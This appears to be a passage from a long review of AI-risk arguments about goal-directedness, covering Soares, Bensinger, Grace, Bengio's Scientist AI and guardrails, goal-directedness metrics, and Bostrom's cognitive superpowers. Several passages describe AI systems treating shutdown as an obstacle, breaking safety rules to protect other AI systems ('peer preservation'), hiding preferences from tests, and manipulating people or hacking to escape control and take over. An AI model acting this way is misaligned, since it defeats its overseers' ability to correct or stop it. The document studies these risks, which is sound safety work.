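Ngo thinks agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and that a system will not acquire just by becoming more intelligent. People naturally connect understanding the world with changing it because evolution selected their ancestors for acting. A language model might learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still have none of the six traits. Similarly, the human visual system does difficult and useful work with hardly any goals of its own.

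He also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. If it holds here, scientific research may be easier to automate than desire. This is weak evidence, because the paradox generalises from past successes and failures in AI and doesn't identify which abilities will come next. Ngo also gives two reasons to expect capable systems to be goal-directed. Training in open-ended environments favours agency, because agents that strategise over long periods do better in them, and a company will pay more for a system that can work out for itself how to reach a goal.

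Scale is the hardest trait to predict. Training tasks are small and short compared with running a country or a large firm, so a system would have to extend what it learned to a much bigger setting. Humans did this, since some people devote their lives to the next millennium even though evolution never selected anyone for caring about it. But almost nobody who wants a coffee orders ten to make sure that at least one arrives. Ngo points out that most people don't think of the errand as maximising the probability of coffee, and would give up if getting one turned out to require world peace. Context could limit an AI system's goals in the same way.

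### Grace's rule-following machine

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the usual reasons to expect goal-directed systems may support a much milder kind of goal-directedness than the kind that leads to catastrophe. The dangerous kind is close to that of a utility maximiser, which has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes, but they will conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

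No physical system can maximise utility perfectly, because the calculations are too large, so Grace places real systems on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and a better one might also open and close the windows. A system at the far end would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks there could be "weak pseudo-agents" near the thermostat's end, which make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about or modifying themselves to pursue it more consistently.

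Her example is a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough of these rules it could tidy a house reliably without searching for ways to do it, though a visitor would naturally say that it wants the house tidy. If it were locked out, it wouldn't try a window unless a rule happened to cover locked doors. It also has no rule that leads it to think about improving itself, so it doesn't tend to become a more coherent agent.

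Grace thinks economic pressure could favour weak pseudo-agents. Customers want goal-directed machines because they would rather state an objective than work out a strategy, and a weak pseudo-agent saves them much of that work. If maximisers are hard to control, they will also cause many smaller unwelcome surprises, which will put buyers off. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

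The market argument depends on buyers seeing the problem before it becomes serious. In Carlsmith's arithmetic, an agent stays honest only while its chance of success is poor, so customers could be satisfied with such a system for years. Grace also imagined a world in which most demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything else. Companies now sell language models as agents that carry out long jobs with tools, so the market has moved some way along her spectrum, though it could stop well short of the mining empire.

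Grace is more convincing about coherence. Inconsistent preferences may give an agent a reason to change, but the change won't necessarily make it a maximiser. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent with its other preferences, and fixes this by valuing them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its attempt to become coherent has left its preferences circular. Grace suspects that repairs usually work better than this, but nobody has measured how fast a real system would improve, or whether it would end up with preferences that make sense.

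### Does success on long tasks require wanting?

The rule-following machine works only where its rules apply. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that this limitation is unavoidable. A large engineering project runs into unforeseen obstacles, and to finish it, a system must keep returning to its original target instead of switching to a new one at each obstacle.

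Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they would start to if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He considers the link between mastering long tasks and wanting almost a tautology, so he thinks it is close to contradictory to expect AI systems to master such tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

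He adds that a system's goals may differ from what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good food, comfort and the admiration of friends, and many use birth control even though it limits how many children they have. Similarly, a system that has become very good at overcoming obstacles may have the wrong goal, and it could then treat its developers' attempts to switch it off as another obstacle.

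Long tasks differ in how much they require this. Soares gives the example of writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, but critics replied at the time that an author can write down the ending first and then plant the hints. Nothing outside the author interferes with that task, whereas the founder of a company has to deal with customers, rivals and regulators who keep doing unexpected things. Soares's argument works for tasks full of surprises, and a task's length is only a rough guide to how many surprises it will involve.

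Some early evidence suggests that the relevant skills go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering problems. Three other tests correlated above 0.8. That fits Soares's view, but stronger models tend to do better at most things, so a high correlation would be unsurprising even if persistence contributed little. The results are also preliminary, and fixing software is only one kind of long task.

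Even if Soares is right about persistence, a persistent system need not have large-scale goals. The warehouse manager with no interest in tomorrow would pass his test, because it works around every breakdown and returns to its target until closing time. It might even resist being switched off at noon, since that would leave orders unpacked. Such resistance is a real danger even without large-scale goals. But the manager, like Carlsmith's system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, has too little time for power to be of much use.

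It also matters whether the persistence comes from the model or from the person using it. Someone could describe each new obstacle to a language model, ask what to do next, and carry out the advice. Together they would keep returning to the target, though the model would do nothing between questions. The combination still wants something in Soares's sense, but the person can change the target by typing a different sentence, and the risk argument concerns systems that would resist that change.

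A review posted beneath the essay accepts its central point and calls it obvious. People who are relieved that language models don't pursue long-term goals and investors who complain that the models can't run a company are both making this observation. The reviewer then lists ways a system might want to finish a long project without being dangerous. It might also want to act with integrity, and want that more. Its desire to finish might take a form that never makes turning on its developers attractive. Or developers might keep people in the loop and not build fully autonomous systems. The reviewer admits that all of these face many difficulties. Soares's essay doesn't discuss them, though, which leaves gaps in its argument from its premises to extinction.

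### Dangerous plans without a dangerous agent

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, puts much less weight on agents. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he says the danger lies in plans, by which he means sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. It doesn't matter to him whether a person, a machine or a random process produced the plan.

Bensinger's thought experiment uses whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a complete human brain on a computer. Suppose someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knows only that it would produce fast emulations. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The task is so hard that any successful plan requires developing knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Most successful plans also include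 gathering resources and removing threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat, since they could build a rival system.

This is a good reason not to treat Ngo's traits as necessary. A system could print such a plan with no self-awareness and no interest in whether anyone followed it. Bensinger wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for explicit premises. In it, he says that a system can have "goals" in the sense his argument requires without a model of itself, perfectly stable aims or direct control over machinery. People could do the physical work for it without understanding the consequences.

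But the thought experiment assumes a large-scale goal, since the plan must achieve something superhumanly ambitious, so it doesn't show that capable systems will have such goals. A plan to tidy a house or pack a day's orders falls outside the argument, so Bensinger and Grace could agree about the rule-following machine. They differ over whether machines of that kind can do advanced science. Bensinger thinks they can't, because a researcher who can't keep directing attention to the few questions that matter could spend a lifetime on the wrong ones. He expects that it would be hard to stop a system that directs its own thoughts this well from also steering events outside itself.

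Even for ambitious tasks, a random plan may be a poor model of what a trained system would produce. A century of patient work by universities could also lead to brain emulation without killing anyone. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe but thinks they are a tiny minority. The conclusion depends on his next claim, that current machine learning is on course to produce plans more like the random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He argues that predicting humans doesn't require being like them, any more than predicting clouds requires being a cloud. That shows a system trained on human writing could be alien inside, but not that its plans would resemble random ones, particularly if developers also train it on whether people approve of the steps.

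Another difficulty with plans that have no agent is that a fixed list of actions would soon fail in a world full of surprises, for the reason Soares gives. A plan that could deliver brain emulation would need to include something that watches what happens and adjusts, perhaps through an instruction to build a machine that does so. The plan would therefore probably have to include an agent, even if Bensinger is right that an agent need not write it.

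### A formula for goal-directedness

These disputes would be easier to settle if people could measure how goal-directed a system is. Ngo doubted that the existing definitions would help. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling a system a maximiser doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", people attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour, but Ngo thought this worked only for someone who already knew which goals were likely.

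MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The goal is a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes. For a single choice among *n* actions, they model an agent that pursues *U* with some degree of reliability *β*, and that takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

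*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*a*, *s*)) / sum of exp(*β* × *U*(*a′*, *s*)) over all *n* actions *a′*.

Here *U*(*a*, *s*) is the expected utility of the action. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. The system's score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = the maximum over *β* of the average of [log *P*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

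where the average covers what the system really does and the logarithms are natural. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms, and the utility of each action has to include its effect on later choices.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It smells where the cheese is and goes there 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The model matches the mouse when exp(*β*) / (exp(*β*) + exp(−*β*)) = 0.8, so exp(2*β*) = 4 and *β* = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that ignores the smell scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because *β* can be negative.

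The score measures evidence of goal pursuit, so it grows with the number of decisions. A perfect mouse scores 6.9 after ten such choices, and the 80% mouse needs 36 to reach the same score. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four and scored optimally behaving agents at each size. The score fell as the target grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

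One of their theorems is relevant to scale. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. A low score for tomorrow would therefore be reassuring about the longer term too, provided the measurement covered everything through which the system could act. A high score for tomorrow, which is roughly what Soares predicts, would not show whether the system also has goals for next week.

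The method has serious practical limits. It requires running different policies in the system's environment, and the computation may be infeasible for large problems. The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses to consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. If a system pursues something the researcher didn't include, its score may be misleadingly low.

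Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. The formula still works here if the two directions have equal utility, because the model then predicts random choice at every *β* and the score is 0. They also ask how finely to describe a goal, which is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in the maze can't show which. In another example, two mice compete for the cheese while each tries to guess what the other will do. With many agents and many choices, the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

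They are right that a score depends on how well a system fits a model that somebody chose, so there is no single number for how goal-directed a system is in general. But two people can still agree on the outcomes they care about, such as whether an administrator keeps access to a server, and then bet on how well they can predict a language model's behaviour by assuming it is trying to block that access.

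### Experiments on language models

A weak system may fail at a task it is pursuing as hard as it can, so performance alone is a poor guide to effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

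(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and every measurement had a random error of about 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can measure well enough to average 17.4 cm but builds towers that average 16.8 cm. It gains 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

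Everitt and colleagues tested each of a model's abilities separately to find out what it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. They asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, one action in five went wrong at random and one status update in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

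They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and said it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the experiment measured a stable characteristic. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

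The experiment is good evidence that a language model can have an ability without making full use of it, as Ngo's distinction between agency and intelligence would suggest. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because all eight models are now old and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. A model may also score low because its developers trained it to be brief, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times.

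More importantly, a high score would show persistence on an assigned task, but not scale. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only how the model pursued the goal in the prompt, not any goals it might have of its own. A test for scale would have to let the model finish its tower and then offer it something that could only be useful later, such as extra access to the computer.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, as it navigated grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the task rather than to incidental features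 of the layout.

They then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that it wanted keys. Picking up the useless key could be a small example of a system pursuing something because it is usually a means to an end, but the model may simply have learned from its training text that keys in games are for collecting.

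Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, separate programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions mostly fitted this map, so some moves that seem to ignore the goal may come from the map showing it in the wrong place. The activity carried more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next step afterwards. Probes like these might eventually show how far ahead a system plans, which its behaviour on short tasks can't reveal, but in this study the task allowed planning only as far as the other side of a small grid.

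## Bengio's proposal: goals, means of action and intelligence together

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, claims with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people could lose control of an AI system only if it has goal-directedness, affordances (means of action) and intelligence together. A system that scores highly on every test of goal-directedness could still be harmless if it knows too little or if its actions don't affect the outside world.

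Carlsmith made no such claim for his three properties. If Bengio and his co-authors are right, a developer can choose whether to leave out goals, means of action or intelligence. They do not claim that the three together are sufficient, and large companies have all three but have not taken over the world.

### The three conditions

A system's *affordances* limit what it can change. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Bengio and colleagues warn against assuming that a system confined to the internet has few affordances. Hackers do a lot of damage over the internet, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Even a system on an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it.

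*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which takes learning, memory and reasoning. It includes breadth, since the proposal describes a system trained for one specialised job as having restricted intelligence.

*Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome in the environment to another when all else is equal. A classifier, which sorts things into categories, has no preference if its training only rewards it for matching the probabilities in the data, but it acquires one if its developers give one category double weight. Likewise, a language model that has only learned to model human text has no goals. Companies then train it to follow instructions and win approval, which typically gives it goals.

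Even a cancer-screening program has a goal in this sense if its makers treat a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. Bengio and his co-authors say that all three properties come in degrees but don't say how much of any of them is dangerous, so their account meets the second requirement less well than Carlsmith's.

They expect goals to go wrong partly because of instrumental convergence and partly because language models learn to imitate people. People protect themselves and sometimes lie, and a model may do the same in situations its developers never considered. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this doesn't seem to help with the user's task. If so, an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation might be enough to make a system with superhuman abilities dangerous,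 even if it was nothing like a utility maximiser.

### Which property to remove

Bengio and his co-authors say that removing any one of the three properties would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". This is a more cautious claim than that it would remove the danger entirely, which should follow if all three are necessary. One reason for caution is that several narrow systems might collude.

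A developer can also rarely reduce any of these properties to zero. If a system had no affordances, nobody could read its answers. Limiting intelligence works for a self-driving car but would defeat the purpose of a system meant to do original science. Goals are the best candidate for elimination, because a machine that only answered questions accurately would still be very useful. Bengio and his co-authors therefore propose to eliminate goals and, as a second precaution, to reduce affordances.

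### A scientist with no stake in the answer

They call their design Scientist AI. It has two parts: a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In symbols, the probability of answer *Y* to question *X* is

*P*(*Y* | *X*, data) = sum over all theories *T* of *P*(*T* | data) × *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*).

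A theory gets a high weight, *P*(*T* | data), if it makes the data likely and is short. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its starting probability.

Suppose two equally short theories fit everything known about a new drug. One predicts a 40% chance that the drug will damage a patient's liver, and the other predicts no damage. Scientist AI should answer 20%, the average of the two. An ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory, since both fit the data, and confidently report that the drug is safe.

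The design also separates what people say from what is true, so the system could learn to predict what liars say without learning to lie. If an author wrote that AI will never surpass humans, the system may treat it as a fact that somebody wrote this, but whether the claim is true is a separate question. The author's motives are among the possible explanations for why they wrote it.

Bengio and his co-authors argue that a theory in the world model is unlikely to contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate scheme would need many more than ten. This is a good argument about the theories, but a neural network has to approximate the sum over them, and the penalty on long theories doesn't directly control what that network learns. Bengio and his co-authors add that the network has a limited computing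 budget, so any scheming would make its predictions worse. That pressure would presumably weaken as the budget grew. They still expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training has a single correct solution and more computation should bring the network closer to it.

Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, which should make it harder for the system to pursue a plan. But it could still have preferences. The classifier that counts one category double also keeps no memory between cases, and its preference is built into its fixed parameters. Scientist AI's lack of goals therefore has to come mainly from its training.

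Even an honest predictor can influence events. Suppose a system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the system had published 5%, they would have stayed calm and the bank would have survived. Either forecast would have looked accurate afterwards, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give, and a system that preferred one outcome could choose the forecast that leads to it. Bengio and his co-authors suggest asking instead how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the forecast. That question has one correct answer, but the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people do see the forecast.

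### The 2026 safety argument

The main advance in 2026 was theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A "disinterested" predictor has no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about. The most important condition is that training must never select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning (training by reward) whenever the reward depends on the future state of the world.

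The same predictor works as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of a specified harm if it gives the answer and if it withholds it. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a set threshold. In one example, *AI Safety* describes a software agent that proposes installing a patch and a predictor that forecasts what the patch would do. *AI Safety* recommends combining such forecasts with independent checks and controls on the whole system.

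For small risks, the change in log-odds depends mostly on the ratio between them, so a guardrail that uses log-odds can block a tiny increase in risk and allow a much larger one. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It would allow an answer that raises the chance from 30% to 40%, which adds only 0.44. For harms that are already likely, developers would need to set the threshold very low or add another rule.

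The safety proof relies on dangerous predictors being rare. To help cause a takeover, a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have to miss the danger in 20 separate steps and has a one in ten chance of missing each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is one in 100 billion billion. A hidden goal would make the errors correlated, but training that never rewards consequences does not directly favor such a goal.

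Errors can also be correlated for an innocent reason, such as a subject missing from the data. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it measures danger against what an ideal reasoner would predict from the same data. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They list requirements for the program that labels the data as claims or facts, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. So the proof is a reason to try to build such a predictor, but it can't show that any existing system is safe.

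Their definition suggests a way to test for goals. Researchers could ask a predictor about past events that its answer can't affect, such as whether it rained in Oslo on a certain day. In half the cases, they would also tell it that answering "yes" will keep it in service. A disinterested predictor should give the same probabilities either way. A consistent shift would reveal a preference, though a predictor that recognised the test could hide its preference.

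### Aguirre's version and a four-part scale

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also names three properties, but only intelligence is on both lists. His other two are autonomy, or independence of action, and generality, or breadth of tasks. He sees the danger in systems that match or exceed the most capable humans in all three. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is only general, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. A self-driving car combines competence with autonomy and needs more careful management. Aguirre wants companies that build systems with all three properties to face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Systems that lack one of the properties would get lighter treatment.

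Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They want to help people match oversight to the kind of agent, and do not claim that catastrophe requires all four properties. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, summarise generality as a range from agents specialised in particular tasks to agents that can move between domains.

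| What the property describes | Bengio and colleagues | Aguirre | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring some outcomes to others | Goal-directedness | Not separate | Goal complexity, in part |
| Being able to change the world | Affordances | Autonomy, in part | Efficacy |
| Acting without human direction | Not separate | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Skill at thinking | Intelligence | Intelligence | Goal complexity, in part |
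| Range of subjects and tasks | Part of intelligence | Generality | Generality |

Some of these matches are loose. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal an agent can handle, whereas goal-directedness is about whether it prefers anything at all. A system might be able to break a huge project into hundreds of steps and still drop it as soon as someone asked. Autonomy also differs from affordances. A program that can decide when to switch one lamp on and off, but can do nothing else, has plenty of autonomy and almost no affordances. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that "agent" still had no standard definition. Their own five dimensions include "temporal coherence", or consistency of memory, context and intent, which none of the other three lists treats separately.

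Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are the most specific about degree. They divide autonomy into six levels, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. On their scale for goal complexity, a level 1 system pursues a single goal fairly directly, a level 3 system breaks a complex goal into smaller ones, and a level 5 system can also generate its own goals without limit. They rate efficacy by how much change an agent can cause and what environment it works in. An agent with limited powers over physical objects scores 3 out of 5, as does an agent with intermediate powers that acts only through people.

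The levels depend on phrases such as "noticeable and persistent changes", so two assessors could easily disagree about a score. An agent that breaks into a bank's computers and moves money also fits none of the three environments (simulated, physical, or reached through human intermediaries), because it isn't in a simulation, doesn't handle physical objects and needs no human help.

Still, efficacy captures something that Bengio's affordances can miss. Suppose a government does whatever Scientist AI's forecasts imply. Bengio and his co-authors would say that the system has few affordances, because it has to give the correct probability and so has no freedom to choose its output. But it could score a 3 or 4 on the efficacy scale, because it acts through people and has a large effect. Its lack of freedom makes scheming less of a concern, but offers much less protection against honest mistakes,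 which could do as much damage as the government's powers allow.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Like a language model, an accurate predictor can become part of an agent if a user or a short program keeps asking it for the next step towards a goal and carries out the answers. A company that pays people to read forecasts and act on them has an obvious reason to automate their work. The essayist Gwern titled an essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, though the tools themselves may want nothing.

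Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves and describe almost exactly this procedure. The user supplies the goal, the program supplies the affordances and a kind of memory, and the predictor supplies the intelligence. The combination is dangerous because it has all three properties, which is consistent with their claim that all three are necessary. But the objection shows that a property's absence from a model is little evidence of safety if someone can quickly add the property. A specification of danger therefore has to describe the whole system that people run, including the code around the model.

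Asking for plans carries a further risk even if nobody builds the loop. Someone might ask for a probable sequence of actions, given that it ends with a working brain emulation by next year. This comes close to Bensinger's randomly drawn plan. The predictor needs no goal of its own, because the condition of success selects the plan. Bengio and his co-authors accept that requests for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. One of their remedies is to reject questions with extremely improbable premises, since predictions based on them may be unreliable. That would block the most reckless requests, but it might also block many of the ambitious ones people would want such a machine for.

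Their main answer is to use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the harm from each question and answer, and block any whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. The 2026 design also lets the system act as an agent, but puts the agency in separate code that people can inspect, and has the predictor check each action. An inspector could then read the goal in the code instead of inferring it from a neural network's behaviour.

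This works reasonably well while the developer controls the system, but someone who steals the predictor or downloads a published copy can delete the guardrail and keep the intelligence. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties. They allow that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one, and hope Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a safe one can be built, so removing goals is partly a way to buy time.

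Aguirre's proposal has the same weakness. He admits that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that others can't easily make autonomous. As possible remedies, he mentions training a system to plan poorly or building one that avoids questions about what to do. If a company is to get lighter liability because its system is passive, it should have to show that the system would stay passive even if others tried to change it. A regulator could give independent engineers a month to try to make a copy autonomous, and refuse the lighter liability if they succeeded.

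### When a person supplies the goal

A machine can be dangerous without goals of its own, as in Nielsen's example of a doomsday cult. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals either. People chose the target and planned the attack. A state intelligence agency could use a far more capable system in the same way, having it break into foreign networks and write persuasive propaganda while officers decided when to strike and when to hide. The cult would not need its machine to act at all if a predictor could tell it how to make a suitable pathogen.

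These catastrophes could be as bad as the ones Bengio describes, but they are of a different kind. In his, people lose control to an AI system, whereas here the system does what its users want and everyone else loses control to those users. A pathogen could cause human extinction in either case, but if a small group rules permanently, some humans still control the future. Such cases therefore don't refute the claim that loss of control to a machine requires all three properties. They would refute the broader claim that a system without goals can't contribute to an existential catastrophe, but Bengio and his co-authors don't claim this, and they list weapons design and election propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI.

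The officers and their software together form an agent with goals, affordances and intelligence, but counting them as one agent makes the three conditions much less useful for deciding which AI systems to restrict, because almost any capable system meets them once a determined person is using it. It also hides some practical differences between this case and an AI that has all three properties itself. Police can arrest conspirators, who have to communicate with each other and may lose their nerve, and a few people can direct only so many systems at once. But this danger may arrive sooner, since the machine needs only one of the three properties.

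Regulators therefore need a separate list for misuse, covering what a system would enable a malicious person to do and who has access to it. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Scientist AI could also be misused. Removing its goals doesn't stop a user who has bad ones, and making it more accurate makes it more useful to that user. Protection then depends on the guardrail and on keeping copies away from people who would remove it.

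## Definitions by the ability to gain power over others

An agent's skills and affordances are hard to judge without knowing its opponents. An AI system with a billion dollars and a good understanding of politics might dominate a small town, but it would be a minor actor in a contest with a large government. Several researchers therefore define a dangerous agent as one that can gain more power than the people and institutions that might oppose it.

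### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom took this approach in 2014. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of his chapters for an online reading group, lists the six skills that he called cognitive superpowers and explains how an AI could use each of them to take control of the world:

- *Intelligence amplification*: it makes itself more intelligent.
- *Strategising*: it achieves distant goals and overcomes opposition.
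- *Social manipulation*: it wins support and talks its way out of human control.
- *Hacking*: it steals money, hardware and infrastructure.
- *Technology research*: it develops weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- *Economic productivity*: it earns the money to pay for everything else.

A skill is a superpower in this sense only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. A program that hacks better than any single person wouldn't qualify if the world's security engineers could keep it out by working together.

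Bostrom singled out these skills because they help an agent prevail over others. He thought that a patient, well-coordinated agent that faced no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence.

He didn't present the six as necessary conditions, since an AI with one of them might use it to get the rest. A system very good at AI research could give itself social skills. *Superintelligence 8* adds that a very manipulative system could persuade human researchers to improve it, and that a good hacker could steal the money to hire them.

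One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that could only trade shares, but did it so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would close the electronic exchanges and make people sign paper contracts in person rather than tolerate this. If that is right, even an enormous advantage at trading gives an agent power only as long as everyone else agrees to keep trading.

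In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence necessarily brings more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom likened the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, but Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison. Others in the group suggested that humans owe their power to culture, which lets them store what they learn and pass it on. This would weaken the argument from brain size, but it does little to reassure us about AI systems that train on much of what humans have written.

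### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post from early 2025, proposes a single milestone to replace the list. Its author advises people to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which act in the real world more effectively than the best groups of humans. Among people, the relevant skills belong to outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. At present they include at least these three:

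- modelling and predicting the world, and especially individual people and groups;
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over several years, and changing the plan as circumstances change.

The author rejects AGI as the milestone because the term doesn't specify which capabilities matter. An AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's cube is not an AGI under many definitions, but it could pay or persuade someone to solve the cube. Some abilities that AGI requires may be harder to build than strategic ones, in which case people who wait for AGI will be watching for the wrong event. The author claims that AI agents will not pose an existential risk until they reach the human level in strategy, but probably will soon afterwards.

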